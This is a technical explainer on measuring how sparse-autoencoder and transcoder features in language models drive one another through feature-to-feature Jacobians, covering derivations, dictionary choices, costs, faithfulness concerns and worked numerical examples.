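# Measuring how a language model's internal features drive one another with Jacobians

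## What a feature-to-feature Jacobian measures

A feature-to-feature Jacobian is a table showing, for one input to a language model, how fast each feature at a later point in the network changes when a feature at an earlier point changes slightly. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as Polish surnames or plural nouns. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use these tables to find out which features drive which others. The literature uses the word "interaction" for two different things.

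### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call that vector the residual stream. It begins as a learned embedding of the token. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is just the embedding plus the outputs of all the earlier layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the update at token position $t$ in layer $l$ as

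$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

The first line is the attention layer. Its attention heads run in parallel and are the only parts of the model that move information from one position to another. A head at position $t$ adds $\sum_s A_{ts} W_O W_V x_s$ to the stream, where $A_{ts}$ is the weight it puts on position $s$. Elhage and colleagues split this computation into two circuits. The QK ("query" and "key") circuit computes the weights $A_{ts}$, which determine where the head copies from. The OV ("output" and "value") circuit is the matrix product $W_O W_V$, which determines what the head copies. If the weights are held constant, the head is a linear function of the stream,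 and slopes through it are easy to compute. Measuring influence on the weights requires a separate method, QK attribution.

The second line is the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each position separately. One matrix turns the stream vector into a longer list of numbers, called neurons. Each neuron passes through a nonlinear function such as $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, and a second matrix maps the result back to the stream vector's original length.

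### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to use as units of explanation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The interference between features stays tolerable because few of them are active at once.

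A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to recover such directions. It converts an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $s$ of feature activations, and then rebuilds $x$ from $s$. In the notation of Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder and decoder are

$$s = \phi(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} s + b^{\text{dec}}.$$

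Training brings $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping almost every entry of $s$ at zero. A penalty on the size of $s$ can enforce this sparsity, as can a function $\phi$ that keeps only the $k$ largest entries. A typical dictionary for a stream of about 1,000 numbers has around 32,000 features, and Farnik and colleagues let 32 of them be active on any token. A feature's row of $W^{\text{enc}}$ determines when it is active and how strongly, and its column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

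A "feature" in this technical sense is one learned direction in a dictionary, with an activation that is zero on most tokens. Some writers prefer "latent". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use that term in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* because the learned directions may not be the ones the model itself uses.

A transcoder has the same two equations and a different target. Where an SAE reproduces its own input, a transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. Dunefsky and colleagues train theirs to minimise

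$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1,$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output, $z(x)$ holds its feature activations and $\lambda$ sets how hard the training presses for sparsity. An SAE therefore describes a vector, while a transcoder is a substitute for a layer.

### Why readable features do not explain a computation

Someone who has convincing labels for every feature in the SAEs before and after an MLP layer knows what goes in and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Farnik and colleagues compare a Python function that takes 5 arguments with one that takes 32,000. A programmer can reason about the first, but reasoning about the second is close to hopeless, however well its variables are named. By the same reasoning, if we want to understand the layer's computation, each downstream feature should depend on only a few upstream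 ones, a property known as computational sparsity.

Ordinary SAE training does not encourage sparse connections between features, since its objective covers only reconstruction and the sparsity of activations. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCALAR* that SAEs trained separately at each layer divide the same material into features inconsistently. A concept that has one feature at one layer may have several narrower features at the next, or none, and each mismatch adds connections that come from the dictionaries rather than the model. Their example is a published circuit in which many "plural nouns" features at successive layers connect densely to one another, although a few shared features would have been enough. The apparent density of connections therefore depends partly on the choice of dictionaries, and Jacobian SAEs make sparse connections part of the training objective.

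The Python comparison is an argument about what people can understand. It gives no evidence that language models are sparsely connected, so one could accept it and still conclude that they are incomprehensible. Only measurement can settle whether their connections are sparse.

A second weakness of labels is that they are usually tested by whether they predict when a feature is active, and a label can pass that test even if the network doesn't use the feature. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations. Measuring a feature's effect on later features at least bears on whether the network uses it.

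### The Jacobian between two dictionaries

To measure the connections across an MLP layer $f$, Farnik and colleagues rewrite the layer as a function from upstream features to downstream features. Start from the upstream activations $s_x$, decode them into a vector, run the MLP on it, and encode the output with the downstream SAE to get $s_y$. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of this composite function:

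$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}.$$

Row $i$ of the Jacobian $J$ corresponds to a downstream feature, and column $j$ to an upstream one. If $J_{ij} = 0.5$, then raising upstream feature $j$ by 0.1 raises downstream feature $i$ by about 0.05, provided the other upstream features stay fixed. When several upstream features change slightly at once, their predicted contributions add, so $\Delta s_y \approx J\,\Delta s_x$. In principle, the same method extends beyond MLPs, since one can decode the upstream features, run any stretch of the model, and encode the output.

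The effect of one upstream feature on one downstream feature is called an edge, and its simplest measure is the slope $J_{ij}$. Dunefsky and colleagues discuss another measure, the product of the slope and the upstream activation, $s_{x,j} J_{ij}$, which estimates how much of the downstream feature's activation would disappear if the upstream feature were removed. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a product of the same form for the edges of their attribution graphs, with part of the model's nonlinearity held fixed. Edges can rank quite differently under the two measures. For example, an edge with a steep slope from a barely active upstream feature ranks high by $J_{ij}$ but low by the product.

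Both numbers apply only to the input they were computed on. The slope through an MLP depends on where its neurons sit on their nonlinear functions, which depends on everything else in the stream. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames at the input of an MLP. An experiment on one text may show that this feature matters for some feature at the output, but not whether a feature for English surnames would have the same effect on another text, or whether the output feature is sometimes inactive when the Polish feature is active. Averaging over many texts gives a general figure but loses the information about each one.

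Transcoders avoid part of this problem. When a feature in one transcoder feeds directly into a feature of a later one at the same token, its contribution is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product is a fixed number, the virtual weight, and only the activation varies with the input. (This is the contribution before the later feature's own ReLU.)

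The encoder also makes the Jacobian miss complete suppression. A downstream feature well below its threshold has a slope of zero with respect to every upstream feature, so an upstream feature that switches it off completely gets an entry of zero on the tokens where this happens.

### Edges and joint effects

Fillingham and colleagues use "interaction sparsity" to mean that there are few important edges. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, use "interaction" in its statistical sense, which is different. Two inputs interact in this sense if the output cannot be written as the sum of two functions, one that leaves out the first input and one that leaves out the second. For features, this means that the influence of upstream feature $j$ on downstream feature $i$ depends on a third feature $k$. This report calls this a joint effect, the part of what several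 features do together that is not the sum of what they do separately.

Negation is a familiar example of one word changing another's effect. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) compares two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A pre-trained transformer rated it positive, and the paper's method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", although "bad" on its own is a negative word. A list of each word's separate effect would leave out this interaction. A simpler network trained from scratch missed the pattern and rated the sentence negative with 97.6% confidence.

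The standard test for a joint effect takes four runs. Run the function with both features present, with each one removed in turn, and with both removed, and combine the results:

$$\Delta_{jk} f = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{without } j) - f(\text{without } k) + f(\text{neither}).$$

This is the mixed difference. It is zero for any function that is additive in the two inputs (*Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, 2026). Tsang and colleagues derive it from calculus. If it is divided by the sizes of the two changes, it approaches the mixed second derivative $\partial^2 f / \partial x_j \partial x_k$ as both changes shrink to zero. For large changes, the mixed difference measures how far the four values are from lying on a plane.

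A small example shows how these quantities can differ. Let a downstream feature be $h = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, and let both upstream features have activation 1, so that $h = 1$. Both slopes are 1. Removing either $a$ or $b$ alone gives $\text{ReLU}(0) = 0$, so $h$ falls by 1, which matches the slope. Removing both gives $\text{ReLU}(-1) = 0$, so $h$ still falls by only 1, although the two separate effects sum to 2. The mixed difference is therefore $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. But the mixed second derivative at $a = b = 1$ is 0, because $h$ equals the linear function $a + b - 1$ near that point.

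It helps to put two other functions beside it, chosen to have the same value and the same slopes at that point.

| Function | Value at $a=b=1$ | Slopes | Mixed second derivative | Mixed difference on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b - 1$ | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $ab$ | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Jacobian at this point is the same for all three, even though the first is purely additive and the other two behave like a logical AND, in which neither input has an effect without the other. The second derivative distinguishes only the product from the other two.

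The Jacobian does register the joint effect if one computes it in more than one context. With $b = 1$, the slope of $h$ in $a$ is 1 for every $a$ between 0 and 1. With $b = 0$ it is 0 over the same range. The mixed difference is the gap between those two slopes, added up along the path from $a = 0$ to $a = 1$:

$$\Delta_{ab} h = \int_0^1 \left[ \frac{\partial h}{\partial a}(t, 1) - \frac{\partial h}{\partial a}(t, 0) \right] dt = 1.$$

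So an edge that is strong on some texts and absent on others suggests that a third feature is involved, but does not show which one.

Why not simply compute second derivatives? *Feature Interaction Interpretability* would be one place to start, but the trouble is general.

That 2020 paper defines an interaction through mixed partial derivatives but acknowledges that typical ReLU networks do not permit them. Janizek and colleagues point out that a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero and methods that rely on them find no interactions. Smooth activation functions do not fully solve the problem. In a network that computes exclusive-or (on if exactly one of two inputs is on), they found that the output was saturated at every data point, so the second derivatives vanished there too, even though the two inputs cancel each other completely.

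The size of a joint effect also depends on how far we move the features. If we lower $a$ and $b$ by $\delta$ instead of removing them, the mixed difference in the ReLU example is 0 for $\delta$ up to one half, and $2\delta - 1$ from there to full removal. A measurement of a joint effect therefore means little without the size of the change that produced it.

In real models, joint effects seem to be common and mostly modest. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 most active SAE features on a prompt, removed many different subsets of them, and checked how well the sum of the separate effects predicted the change in the model's behaviour. They measured the model's output rather than a downstream feature, so their figures include the effects of all the computation in between. In all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour,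 the sum left some of the change on the median prompt unexplained, though often not much. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it left about 2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 12% when they replaced the SAE directions with random rotations of them. The unexplained share generally fell when they removed only half of each feature's contribution, as one would expect if smaller changes encounter less nonlinearity.

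## Choosing the dictionaries at each end

The choice of dictionaries determines what an edge means. Some edges pass through the model's own MLP, while others pass through a network that researchers trained to imitate it. An edge's value also depends on which of the downstream feature's two vectors we use to read the feature, and on whether we read it before or after its threshold.

### Reading the downstream feature

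One can measure an edge into an SAE feature by taking the dot product of the change in the downstream vector with either the feature's encoder vector or its decoder vector, but the two can give very different results. Suppose a downstream SAE has two features with decoder vectors $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. An encoder that separates them perfectly needs $e_1 = (1, -0.75)$ and $e_2 = (0, 1.25)$. If an upstream feature adds exactly $d_2$ to the vector, feature 1's activation does not change, since $e_1 \cdot d_2 = 0$, but measuring with the decoder gives an edge of $d_1 \cdot d_2 = 0.6$ into feature 1.

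A dictionary with more features than dimensions must have overlapping decoder vectors, so decoder readings will produce many such edges. Real encoders don't separate their features perfectly either, but the encoder is still the right choice for finding out what makes a feature fire, and the methods below all use it. The decoder reading instead measures how far the vector moved along the direction the feature writes. With a transcoder, only the encoder can be used at the downstream end, because the encoder vector applies to the MLP's input and the decoder vector to its output.

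The encoder computes a raw value for each feature, the pre-activation, and a function such as ReLU turns this into the activation by setting it to zero if it is too low. The two have the same slope when the feature is active, because the usual functions pass high values through unchanged. When the feature is inactive, the activation has a slope of zero, but the pre-activation still responds to changes in the input. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which traces circuits in image generators, uses the pre-activation as its target for this reason. The pre-activation is also an exact sum of the upstream contributions once the remaining nonlinearities are held constant.

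Using pre-activations partly fixes the Jacobian's failure to detect complete suppression. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which features for known names suppress. The pre-activation of a "can't answer" feature can show what is suppressing it, but someone first has to pick that feature out of millions of inactive ones. Ameisen and colleagues did this by comparing prompts with known and unknown names.

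The slopes also depend on how each feature is scaled. If we double a ReLU feature's encoder vector and bias and halve its decoder vector, the dictionary's output stays the same, but every slope into the feature doubles and every slope out of it halves. Slopes can therefore be compared only when features are scaled by the same convention. Mazur and colleagues rescale each decoder vector to length 1 after every training step.

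### Through the MLP or around it

With one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, an input feature's effect on an output feature passes through the model's own nonlinearity. Farnik and colleagues apply the output SAE's encoder to the MLP's output and differentiate the resulting feature activation. The slope is computed through the actual MLP, at the reconstructed input. Dunefsky and colleagues object that this slope changes with the input, so no part of the edge between two features describes the MLP in general.

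A per-layer transcoder has one dictionary for each MLP and applies the nonlinearity inside each feature. Transcoders replace all the MLPs, so an edge between two features passes through none of them and ends at the pre-activation in the later feature's encoder. Because the virtual weight is fixed, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, expect a feature to be active on any text where its main upstream contributor is active, unless features with negative edges suppress it.

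These edges cover different stretches of the model. An SAE-pair edge goes from the input of an MLP to its output, whereas a transcoder edge goes from the output of one MLP to the input of a later one. Farnik and colleagues also argue that the two methods are used to answer "fundamentally different questions". In their view, an active transcoder feature shows that the MLP is computing something related to a concept, while an SAE pair shows which input features went into an output feature. They therefore see no meaningful way to compare the two numerically, at least without much better automatic tests of interpretability.

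Ameisen and colleagues instead call SAEs suboptimal for circuit analysis because SAEs decompose representations rather than computations. They use transcoders so that the effect of one feature on another is linear. This does not seem to reduce the quality of the features much. Dunefsky and colleagues labelled 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE trained on the same MLP's inputs, without knowing which was which. They found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, a difference too small to be meaningful. Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs with identical architectures to reconstruct the same MLP outputs in an image generator, and the transcoders did as well or slightly better for a given sparsity.

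But a transcoder can match an MLP's outputs through a different mechanism, so good reconstruction does not show that it works the way the MLP does. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes the move from SAEs to transcoders as a bigger change than researchers realised at the time. An SAE only has to describe a vector, so an awkward one makes the computation hard to follow but does not misrepresent what the vector contains.

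Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in its input, for which a transcoder normally finds the right solution, $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs the same vector, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature for that whole vector, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. The transcoder's Jacobian at that vector had entries linking the three places, although the layer treats them independently. An edge computed through this transcoder would therefore misdescribe the layer, even though it would be exact for the transcoder. Penalising the difference between the two Jacobians during training removed the memorised feature, but Olah doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, where superposition blurs the Jacobian.

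So using a transcoder makes the edge fixed and linear, but it carries a risk that using the SAE pair avoids. How large is that risk in practice?

### Transcoder features that are neurons in disguise

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the neurons of the MLPs they replace. These MLPs are gated, so each neuron multiplies two transformed copies of the input. When a neuron is strongly active, it responds mainly to either the sum or the difference of its two input weight vectors, depending on the sign of its activation. The paper defines a neuron feature as a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both align with the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

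Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary but account for much of the activation in late layers. At the 0.6 threshold, in a single layer two thirds of the way through each model, they made up 5.9% of the dictionary and 57.9% of activations in Gemma 3 1B, and 37.1% of the dictionary and 82.8% of activations in Gemma 3 27B. At the stricter threshold, their average share of activations over the later half of each model ranged from 14% to 59% across the 13 transcoders, with most above a third.

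Shabalin and Piotrowski next tested how well the transcoder's slopes match the MLP's. Each active transcoder feature contributes the outer product of its decoder and encoder vectors, $d_f e_f^\top$, to the transcoder's Jacobian. They flattened the sum of these products and the real MLP's Jacobian into vectors and took the cosine between them. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. Some shortfall from 1 is unavoidable with so few active features, but keeping an equal number of the model's own neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher in late layers. Chaining edges through a transcoder uses its slopes in place of the MLP's, so a score of 0.3 is weak evidence for reading transcoder edges as the effects of small changes in the model.

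Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match. This suggests the unmatched features are partly accidents of training, but the result depends on the type of transcoder. Those transcoders kept a fixed number of features active per token, while transcoders with a learned threshold for each feature had 67,000 repeatable features at a width of 262,000, and only 13,000 neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain this large repeatable group, so it is too strong to conclude that only neuron features are stable in general.

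The neurons themselves could serve as the dictionary. Keeping only the most active neurons in each layer damages the model's predictions. But after training a linear map to correct the pruned output, Shabalin and Piotrowski got predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders gave. The transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, so some of what they capture seems to matter little for the model's behaviour.

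Transcoders do better than neurons on fine-grained concepts. For 1,500 common word pairs such as "social security", the text that most strongly activated the best-matching transcoder feature contained the pair 75.6% of the time, compared with 0.0% for neurons. When asked to translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons with mixed meanings. One of the transcoders had features that combined these neurons into something close to "red".

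A graph built from neurons is therefore a sensible baseline for late layers, and a transcoder feature that matches no neuron needs more checking before we use it as a step in an explanation. Neuron features are much rarer in most early layers, where transcoders add more. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the MLP has neurons. Their slope results cover only small changes, and they did not test whether large interventions have the same effects in the transcoder and the model.

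SAEs on MLP outputs also have some neuron features. In one that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained, 4.4% of features matched a neuron at a looser threshold of 0.5, and these accounted for 19% of activations. But with a pair of SAEs, the derivative goes through the real MLP, so it uses the MLP's own slopes, not a substitute's, even when the features are poorly chosen.

### Features that span several layers

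In per-layer transcoders, similar features often appear at many successive layers, which clutters the graph. A cross-layer transcoder lets one feature write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. As with per-layer transcoders, each edge passes through a learned substitute and ends at an encoder and a pre-activation, but it adds up everything the feature writes on the way. The number of decoder parameters is multiplied by roughly half the number of layers in the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and about 3,800 for the 9-billion one. With equal training compute, they found that cross-layer transcoders did as well as per-layer ones or better.

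*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how a cross-layer transcoder can hide steps in a network's computation. The paper's toy network computes $(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$ in two layers, the XORs first and the AND second. The transcoder reproduced every output without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, so its graph had no edge from the XORs to the AND. Sparsity training encourages this shortcut because a feature that is already active can write to more layers with little added penalty. The penalty depends on the length of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors, and writing equally strongly to four layers instead of one only doubles that length.

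The network had only 16 possible inputs, which makes a lookup table unusually easy. The evidence from real models is suggestive. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while matched per-layer transcoders did not show this pattern. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the top prediction came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, but those dictionaries came from separate projects and may differ in other ways. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a cross-layer feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93), though a feature can be real without resembling a neuron. Per-layer transcoders are still used. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for instance, builds its circuits from dictionaries of 163,840 features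 per layer.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that shares features across layers in another way. In the standard form, each feature has a single activation, computed from the stream at several layers, and a separate decoder vector for each layer. This makes it easy to follow one concept through the model but awkward to measure edges, because a feature has no single place in the order of computation. To measure an edge, one has to choose a layer, change the upstream feature there, run the model's own layers from that point, and count only the part of the downstream encoder's input that comes from later layers. The target can be either the downstream feature's activation or its pre-activation.

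Crosscoder features may also be less shared across layers than they appear. *fmxcoders* reports that standard crosscoder features have decoder weights spread evenly over the layers, but that on average only one or two layers effectively drive each feature's activation.

The remaining choice is to put ordinary SAEs on the residual stream at adjacent layers. The effect then passes through the model's own attention and MLP, we read it with the downstream encoder, and again either target is possible. If the layers between them compute $x' = x + B(x)$, the slope of downstream pre-activation $i$ in upstream feature $j$ is

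$$e_i \cdot d_j + e_i^\top J_B\, d_j,$$

where $J_B$ is the Jacobian of $B$. The first term is what the stream carries over unchanged. It is near 1 when both SAEs have learned the same feature, so a strong edge may mean only that the feature is still there. Subtracting this term leaves what the layer computed. Mismatched features at the two layers add further edges, as in the "plural nouns" circuit. Despite this, SAEs on the stream are useful for analysing attention scores, which heads compute from whole stream vectors.

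The SAE pair needs the fewest assumptions to support a claim about what one MLP does on one input. Transcoders are more practical for tracing a whole prompt, and per-layer transcoders are safer when the goal is to study the intermediate steps.

| Choice | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SAE pair around an MLP | Slopes come from the real MLP | Each edge holds for one input |
| Per-layer transcoders | Linear edges with fixed weights | The substitute may use another mechanism |
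| Cross-layer transcoders | Fewer repeated features, shorter graphs | Can skip intermediate steps |
| Residual-stream SAEs | Cover everything the next layer reads | Carried-over features crowd the edges |
| Crosscoders | One feature follows a concept across layers | No natural upstream and downstream |
| The MLP's own neurons | No dictionary to train | Mixed meanings, poor on rare concepts |

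## Computing the Jacobian through an MLP layer

With an SAE on each side of an MLP, we can compute the derivatives of the output features with respect to the input features by multiplying a few known matrices. For a given set of active features, only one of these matrices changes from token to token.

### The chain rule

Farnik and colleagues write the map from input features to output features as four functions applied from right to left:

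$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k.$$

Here $\tau_k$ is TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations. The input SAE's decoder $d_x$ has weights $W_x^{\text{dec}}$, and the output SAE's encoder $e_y$ has weights $W_y^{\text{enc}}$ and its own TopK. Between the decoder and the encoder, the MLP $f$ maps the decoded vector $\hat{x}$ to $y = W_2\,\phi(z) + b_2$, where $z = W_1 \hat{x} + b_1$ is the vector of inputs to its neurons.

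By the chain rule, the derivative of the whole map is the product of the derivatives of its steps.

| Step | Derivative |
|---|---|
| TopK on the input features | 1 for a selected feature, 0 for any other |
| Decoder | $W_x^{\text{dec}}$ |
| Into the neurons | $W_1$ |
| Neuron nonlinearity | $\text{diag}(\phi'(z))$ |
| Out of the neurons | $W_2$ |
| Encoder with TopK | the row of $W_y^{\text{enc}}$ for a selected feature, 0 for any other |

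The nonlinearity gives a diagonal matrix because each neuron's output depends only on that neuron's own input. If both features are active, multiplying the steps together gives

$$J_{ij} = \sum_{\ell} \left(W_y^{\text{enc}} W_2\right)_{i\ell}\; \phi'(z_\ell)\; \left(W_1 W_x^{\text{dec}}\right)_{\ell j},$$

and if either is inactive, $J_{ij} = 0$. The same result in matrix form is

$$J^{\text{(active)}} = W_y^{\text{enc(active)}}\, W_2 \cdot \text{diag}(\phi'(z)) \cdot W_1\, W_x^{\text{dec(active)}},$$

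where "active" means keeping only the encoder rows and decoder columns of the active features.

Each term in the sum is feature $j$'s effect on feature $i$ through one MLP neuron, $\ell$. It is the product of feature $j$'s effect on the neuron, the neuron's current slope, and the neuron's effect on feature $i$. An edge can therefore be broken down into contributions from individual neurons. The biases don't appear in the product, but they affect the slopes by shifting $z$. The slopes also differ somewhat depending on whether $z$ is computed from the SAE's reconstruction or the model's real activation. The formula holds for the plain MLPs in GPT-2 and Pythia, but gated MLPs, which most recent models use, need an extra term.

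### The active block

For two dictionaries of 32,000 features each, the full Jacobian has about a billion entries per token. At four bytes per entry, a batch of 1,000 tokens takes about 4 terabytes. But with $k = 32$, at most $32^2 = 1{,}024$ entries per token can be nonzero, and storing only this active block reduces the batch to about 4 megabytes.

The zeros on the output side come from the output SAE, since a feature outside the top 32 stays at zero when the input changes slightly. On the input side, they come from the added TopK step, $\tau_k$. The decoder has a column for every feature, active or not, so without this step an inactive feature would usually have a nonzero slope. That slope would describe switching on a 33rd feature, which the SAE's encoder never does. Adding $\tau_k$ leaves the activations unchanged, because $s_x$ already has at most 32 nonzero entries, but it does change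 the derivative. A tiny increase in an inactive feature leaves that feature outside the top 32, so TopK resets it to zero and its whole column of the Jacobian is zero.

Restricting the Jacobian to active features is a choice about what to measure, and the formula also works without that restriction. Including an inactive input feature's decoder column lets us estimate what the feature would do if it came on. To see what is holding down the inactive output features, we can keep every encoder row and read the pre-activations. With 32 active input features, keeping every row means computing about a million slopes per token, which is manageable for a few prompts but not for a training run.

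Even within the active block, the formula assumes that the selection of features stays fixed, but larger changes can alter it. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) examines cases in which setting one feature to zero changes which features the next SAE selects. A derivative computed at fixed selection misses that change.

### What it costs

Automatic differentiation could also compute the active block, but it would need 32 backward passes, one per active output feature. The closed form needs three matrix multiplications and some elementwise operations. For a model of width 1,000 with 4,000 neurons, both methods take about 260 million multiplications per token. The closed form is faster because it does them in a few large matrix products, which graphics processors handle well.

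Nearly all of that arithmetic goes into computing the products $W_y^{\text{enc}} W_2$ and $W_1 W_x^{\text{dec}}$. After the dictionaries are trained, one can compute both products once for all features and store them, at 128 million entries each. Each token then takes about 4 million multiplications. This shortcut is unavailable during training because the SAE weights change at every step.

Farnik and colleagues need the Jacobian at every training step because they penalise its size. They timed ten runs of each kind on Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters, using 100 million tokens and an RTX 3090 graphics card. Training a pair of SAEs with the Jacobian penalty took 72 minutes on average, and training one ordinary SAE took 33. Two ordinary SAEs would take 66 minutes, which leaves about 6 for the Jacobian. That is probably an underestimate, since training two SAEs separately means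 running the language model twice, but the Jacobian clearly doesn't account for most of the training time.

The method gets some of its speed from TopK, which gives every token a block of the same size, so the blocks can be stacked into a batch. In SAEs with a ReLU, the number of active features varies from token to token, which makes batching harder.

### A worked example

Take an MLP with three neurons, two input features and two output features. Write $P = W_1 W_x^{\text{dec}}$ for the effect of the input features on the neurons, and $Q = W_y^{\text{enc}} W_2$ for the effect of the neurons on the output features:

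$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The neurons use ReLU, their biases are $(0, 0, 0.5)$, and the other biases are zero. All four features are active throughout.

Suppose the input features have activations $(2, 1)$. The neurons' inputs are $z = (2,\ 3,\ -0.5)$, so neurons 1 and 2 are on with slope 1, and neuron 3 is off with slope 0. The Jacobian is

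$$J = Q \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} P = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now lower the second input feature to 0.2. The neurons' inputs become $(2,\ 2.2,\ 0.3)$, so all three neurons are on and

$$J = QP = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The edge from input feature 2 to output feature 2 has gone from 1 to −1, while the other three edges are unchanged. The change comes from neuron 3, which contributes nothing to this edge when it is off and $2 \times 1 \times (-1) = -2$ when it is on. Neuron 2 contributes $1 \times 1 \times 1 = 1$ in both cases.

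In this example, the feature's own activation changes the edge's sign, but another feature could do the same. If a third input feature added 1 to neuron 3's input, the neuron would also be on at $(2, 1)$, and the edge would be −1 there too. Pythia's neurons use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, so their slopes change gradually instead of jumping between 0 and 1, but edges can still change sign.

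### Checking the formula

Mistakes in a hand-derived derivative, such as a transposed matrix or a missing mask, are easy to make and can still produce plausible numbers. The simplest test is a central difference, which computes the output with an input feature raised by a small amount $h$ and again with it lowered by $h$, then divides the difference by $2h$. For the edge from input feature 2 to output feature 2 at $(2, 1)$, $h = 0.1$ gives exactly 1. With $h = 0.7$ the result is about 0.71, because the lower point lies in the region where neuron 3 is on. A mismatch may therefore be due to too large a step rather than an error in the formula.

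*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* applies this test to a whole transformer block of Pythia-70m, with the keys and values of earlier positions held fixed. It compares the Jacobian with central differences and with a separate automatic derivative along random directions, and reports the largest relative error. The experiments use double precision because computing the attention softmax in single precision pushed one comparison slightly past its tolerance.

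### Skip connections and normalisation

Farnik and colleagues place their first SAE directly on the vector that $W_1$ multiplies, so their formula covers the MLP alone. Fillingham and colleagues extend it to the surrounding block, which first normalises the stream vector and finally adds the MLP's output back to the stream. If the normalisation $h$ acts on each number separately, the active block becomes

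$$J^{\text{(active)}} = W_y^{\text{enc(active)}} \left( I + W_2\, \text{diag}(\phi'(z))\, W_1\, \text{diag}(h'(\hat{x})) \right) W_x^{\text{dec(active)}}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ gives the carried-over part of each edge, as with SAEs at adjacent layers of the stream.

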